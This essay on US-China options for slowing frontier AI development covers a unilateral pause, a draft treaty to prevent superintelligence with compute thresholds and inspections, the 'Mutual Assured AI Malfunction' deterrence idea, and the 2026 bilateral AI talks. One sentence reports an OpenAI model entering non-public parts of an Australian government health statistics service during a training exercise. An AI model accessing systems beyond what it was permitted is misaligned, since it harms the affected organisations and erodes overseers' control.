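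If the United States slowed down until its lead was gone, it would be tied with China, not defeated. American labs would still have several times as much compute as Chinese labs, and they could speed up again. The United States could therefore slow down until China gets close and then resume. Lifland and his colleagues propose a similar policy as a fallback. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, they would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

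A government that used a three-month lead to pause would have difficulty knowing when to resume. Analysts' estimates of the gap differ by more than three months, Chinese labs may have unreleased models, and a lab that has stopped a large training run needs time to get back to full speed. A cautious government would therefore have to resume well before the measured gap reached zero, perhaps after only a few weeks. That is enough time to fix a specific fault in a model or warn the owners of vulnerable software, but Lifland thinks safety needs years, which no American policy could provide unless China slowed down too.

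## Slowing both sides by agreement or by threat

The United States and China could agree to slow down together, or each could hold back because it feared what the other would do.

An agreement will last only if each government prefers slowing together to racing, can check what the other is doing, and has time to respond to cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage.

### Whether both governments would want it

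In the game theory models, whether a government prefers a slowdown depends mainly on how dangerous it thinks AI is and how much it values winning. The terms of the slowdown also matter. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and both countries accept a limit that halves their rate of progress. China would then need twelve months to reach the present American level, so the American lead would double in time, though the gap in ability would stay the same.

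If the two countries instead agreed on a ceiling at the present American level, Chinese labs could keep working until they reached it, and after six months the countries would be tied. Washington therefore has good reason to want the speed limit and Beijing to want the ceiling, even if both are equally worried about safety. If Salib is right that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, Beijing would reject a speed limit alone.

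American officials gave little sign in 2026 of wanting to slow both sides, whether by agreement or by threat. In June the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China getting ahead was the greatest risk in AI, above safety problems and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Xi has often called for human control of AI, but he hasn't proposed developing it more slowly. Public statements are imperfect evidence, since a government that wanted a deal might hide its eagerness in order to get better terms.

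### Catching a cheat in time

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention against biological weapons. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret program. The nuclear arms agreement of the same year worked better, partly because each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite.

AI falls somewhere between the two. A frontier data center is hard to hide because it covers a large area and can use as much electricity as a city. But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a more capable model. A better training method can be easier to hide than a data center, since it may fit in a few pages of notes.

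Detecting a violation is useful only if there is still time to act. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted Iran to need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, so that other governments could react if Iran expelled the inspectors. The warning time under an AI agreement would depend on what the agreement lets each country keep.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

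The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has written a full treaty that tries to meet these conditions. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose postponing superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Nearly every other country would have to join, because a halt by the two leaders alone would last only until the next-best developers caught up, probably in a couple of years.

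The treaty would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 calculations, new training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without permission.

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the ban would cover a new model trained with that many. People could keep using the models they already had.

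Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. By a rough calculation, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and about five years to reach the upper one.

Governments would find existing chips by combining sales records and company reports with electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary declarations would be enough, because each of the two leading countries would assume the other was hiding chips.

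The treaty would also ban some research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the calculations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, few enough that anyone could train it legally. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

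The ban would cover work that makes general models more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Work on specific uses such as self-driving cars could continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that developers of medium-sized models were using only approved methods.

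### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues openly acknowledge their proposed treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without useful AI, companies and investors would lose money, and the United States would give up its technological lead. Inspections could expose secrets. A government could also abuse its power to track researchers and control AI infrastructure, although Scher and colleagues think a private company in sole possession of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

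Under the treaty, American labs would keep their existing models, and Chinese labs couldn't legally train new ones to match the best of them. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated twenty times as many calculations as the treaty would allow. The United States would mainly give up the chance to use its extra chips to get further ahead. A Chinese negotiator might object that the treaty would keep China in second place.

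Scher and colleagues think these burdens are justified because even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Many people would agree if they believed the chance was that high. An official who thinks it is one in a thousand, or that researchers will solve the problem in two years, has much less reason to accept decades of inspections.

The treaty's greatest weakness is probably how little time it leaves for a response. At the same rate as before, a country that expelled the inspectors from a data center with 100,000 H100s could reach the upper threshold in about seven hours, and in a month it could do a hundred times as much computation. Preparing the data and fixing failures would add time, but the total would still be far shorter than the year that negotiators wanted from Iran. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them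 might extend the delay to a decade or more, but their treaty would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI.

Part of the plan is also out of date, because it was meant to stop development before AI could do much of the work of AI research. By the drafters' reasoning, once such models exist, governments have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Amodei places the speed-up from recursive self-improvement in the summer of 2026, less than a year after the draft appeared. A treaty signed now would therefore need more intrusive checks than those in the draft.

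### Which checks already exist

| Check | State at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Counting new chips as they leave the factory | Feasible, because few companies make them, but the two countries share no register | Smuggling, and chips made inside China |
| Finding large data centers from satellite pictures and electricity use | Feasible | Reveals size but not use |
| Keeping inspectors inside data centers | Feasible if both governments consent | Inspectors may learn secrets |
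| Making chips report their location | Before Congress, in the Chip Security Act | Owners may tamper with the chip or refuse software updates |
| A device on the chip that tells training from ordinary use | Still to be built in a form that a hostile state can't defeat | Countries would need inspectors until it worked |
| Detecting banned research | Only general methods, such as interviews and whistleblowers | A small group could work in secret, perhaps with AI doing much of the research |

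The checks that work now mostly count and locate hardware. They would be enough to reveal a large undeclared data center, but not to show that a declared one was obeying the rules.

Milder agreements need different checks. If both countries adopted a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes, only an inspector inside a lab could tell whether it was using its newest model to improve the next. Chinese inspectors at Anthropic would learn a great deal about how it builds models, while American inspectors at Moonshot would probably learn less that was new. Inspection would therefore hurt the leader more and raise pass-through. Each country could instead rely on its own evaluators and share their findings, which would protect secrets but require much more trust.

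An exchange of test methods needs hardly any checking, because neither country loses much if the other ignores them, but it does nothing directly to slow either country down.

### Restraint by threat

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a way to restrain both countries without a treaty. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened state would sabotage the project, covertly if possible and by attacking data centers as a last resort. If each state expects this, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

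Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position. To make it more stable, they want states to explain what would provoke them, build data centers away from cities, and let rivals see enough of a project to know it isn't a bid for dominance.

MAIM has an advantage over a treaty, since neither government has to trust the other or sign anything. It also fits Katzke and Futerman's point that a losing state would have a strong reason to attack a winner. But MAIM requires the threatened state to attack first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve, whereas under mutual assured destruction a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss.

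The closer comparison is with attacks on countries that were trying to build a bomb. In 1963 American officials considered stopping China's nuclear program by force and sounded out the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. The United States was vastly stronger than China and feared a nuclear-armed China, but it let the program continue, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by putting more people and money into a secret program.

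These cases suggest that states often tolerate a rival's breakthrough, and that sabotage can drive a program underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that superintelligence might threaten other states with total domination, which China's bomb did not. That distinction is fair if leaders believe it, but Rendall and colleagues doubt they would until late in the race.

Critics of MAIM also ask how a state would know when to act. A rival can see a new data center, but a better training method or a model that has begun to improve itself may leave no trace outside the lab. Filters caught fallout from the Soviet test, and the Modern War Institute's doubt that AI will have an equivalent applies here too. A state that can't see the breakthrough may act too late, or attack a harmless project because it fears missing a dangerous one.

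Even with perfect information, it would be hard to say what counts as a bid for dominance. AI gradually took over more of the labs' research in 2026, and no single step looked like a declaration of intent. There is no public sign that China responded with the kind of sabotage MAIM predicts. Chinese officials may not have considered it a bid for dominance, may have judged an attack too dangerous, or may have acted in secret. The threat of sabotage is a poor deterrent if its targets can't tell which of these is true.

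Chinese labs also have a reason not to sabotage American projects, because doing so would slow their own progress as long as they learn from American models. That reason disappears if the leader stops releasing its best models, so the threat of sabotage may be weakest before then, when slowing down would be easiest.

Escalation is the most serious problem. A physical attack on a data center in the United States or China would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, which could hardly ignore it. Covert interference could also escalate, though it looks safer, because the victim may mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage or retaliate against the wrong state. Nobody has shown how to make a threat frightening enough to restrain a government that thinks it is about to win, but limited enough that carrying it out doesn't start a war.

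The two approaches can also work together. Scher and colleagues rely first on sanctions and then on unspecified means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a violator. A threat attached to a treaty is easier to understand because the treaty has already defined a violation and inspectors can report one. But a general fear of sabotage gives each country a reason to hide its data centers, which would make a treaty harder to verify.

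### The talks of 2026

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI in Geneva in May 2024, without much result. They agreed to try again after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, in the United States in September. The ministry didn't describe what anyone said.

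Xi's state visit to Washington later that month produced the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side, and they are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The governments agreed to "exchange views" on risks and benefits, and neither statement mentions limits on training, shared safety standards or inspections. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

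People compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone," but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using it. Two months later, the governments still hadn't said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

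That danger is plausible. During a training exercise in June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese officials would need to hear quickly that it was an accident and have some reason to believe it. A working channel would help them hear quickly. It would also make MAIM a little less dangerous by giving each side a way to explain a failure before anyone retaliated.

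On November 10, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Bessent described a somewhat wider agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary of the talks didn't list either subject. Bessent also said the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

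Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third meeting of the year. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", but later in the interview he said it covered only the launch of a "major military operation". The broader version would affect many drones and air defenses, while the narrower one would change very little. Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

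China's official account doesn't show which version is right. The state news agency's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's call for AI to remain under human control but no military pledge. Xi may have agreed to something that Beijing chose not to publicize, or Bessent may have turned a general remark into a commitment. Neither country can accuse the other of breaking a commitment until someone publishes its text.

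In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent added that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Neither Trump nor Xi proposed a slowdown. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said the two sides might prefer to start with farm trade, which is easier than AI or chip controls.

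Both governments had also promised a separate session of the dialogue for November, which is harder to trace. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri still described the next session as set for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in Caixin. Neither government had announced a result by then. Abiri wanted the talks to turn to what developers must do before they release a system, where the two countries could make progress without agreeing about speed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

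By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to talk, to warn each other of serious incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in some military decisions. They hadn't agreed to limit AI development or to let anyone check it.

### What Beijing wants from an agreement

Chinese commentary on the dialogue was more specific than the official statements. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, drew on conversations with people close to the Chinese negotiators. It proposed three subjects for November:

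- A common way of classifying risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control.
- Rules for reporting incidents, with deadlines, a list of the information to share, and consequences for a country that fails to report.
- A wider framework in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

The proposal on incidents goes further than anything in the September statements. A channel with deadlines and penalties would be a small agreement with real obligations, and it would give both countries practice at checking each other's reports. But Yuyuan Tantian is only close to the state, and China's leaders haven't publicly adopted these details. The account also quoted a California state senator, Jerry McNerney, who thought his state could build cooperation with China faster than Washington could.

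China's formal proposals instead emphasize wide access to AI and a larger role for developing countries. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It says that AI should stay under human control, but also that every country has an equal right to develop it, and it objects to exclusive groups that hold others back. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered to host it in Shanghai.

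None of this is a proposal to slow down. The part about equal rights is an argument against American chip controls, which Beijing sees as the main attempt to hold it back. That helps explain why the Chinese government dismissed Amodei's September plan as a Cold War script. The plan kept those controls, so a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that it would slow China through the controls as well as by agreement.

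The dismissal is less convincing as a response to pacing itself. Amodei also wanted limits on American companies, including his own. Xi's demand for human control would mean little if AI became capable faster than anyone could learn to control it. Chinese officials could accept limits on speed and still object to the chip controls. According to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026), they described the dialogue in September as an "important pathway" for advancing AI. This suggests they want safety talks to help China's AI develop, not restrain it.

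### Whether a wide American lead would help

Anthropic holds that a large American lead would make Beijing more willing to agree on safety. Bessent similarly said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. There is some logic to this, because a country that is far behind has little chance of winning, so it gives up less by stopping and gains more from any limit on the leader.

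In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, Japan accepted a limit of three tons of large warships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. It agreed largely because it knew that the Americans could outbuild it if the race continued. In return, the Americans promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

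The American nuclear monopoly suggests the opposite. In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy under international control and to give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bombs, would have had to accept inspections first. It refused, partly because the plan would have left the Americans as the only people who knew how to make a bomb. The two countries didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal.

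The difference may be that battleships take years to build and are easy to count. Japan could accept second place because it could see how far behind it was and would have plenty of warning if the Americans cheated. A country that is behind in AI has neither assurance. If the leader secretly broke the agreement, it could gain a decisive strategic advantage before the follower noticed. Similarly, in Roussel and colleagues' model, a comfortable lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing.

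The talks only weakly support Bessent's claim. China was already discussing AI with the United States in 2024 and had made its own governance proposals before that. It agreed to the 2026 dialogue in a year when its best models were catching up on some measures. The incidents of that summer, or a wish to loosen the chip controls, may explain its willingness to talk better than the size of the American lead does.

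Beijing would probably respond more to whether the gap was growing or shrinking than to its size. If Chinese officials expected the United States to keep pulling further ahead, an agreement that stopped the gap from growing would be attractive even if it left China behind. If they expected to catch up within a year or two, they would do better to wait. Tight chip controls could therefore make China more willing to agree, as Salib hopes, but only if Washington would relax them in exchange. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the newest controls to test the truce between the two countries. The United States had not publicly offered to relax those controls in exchange for anything.
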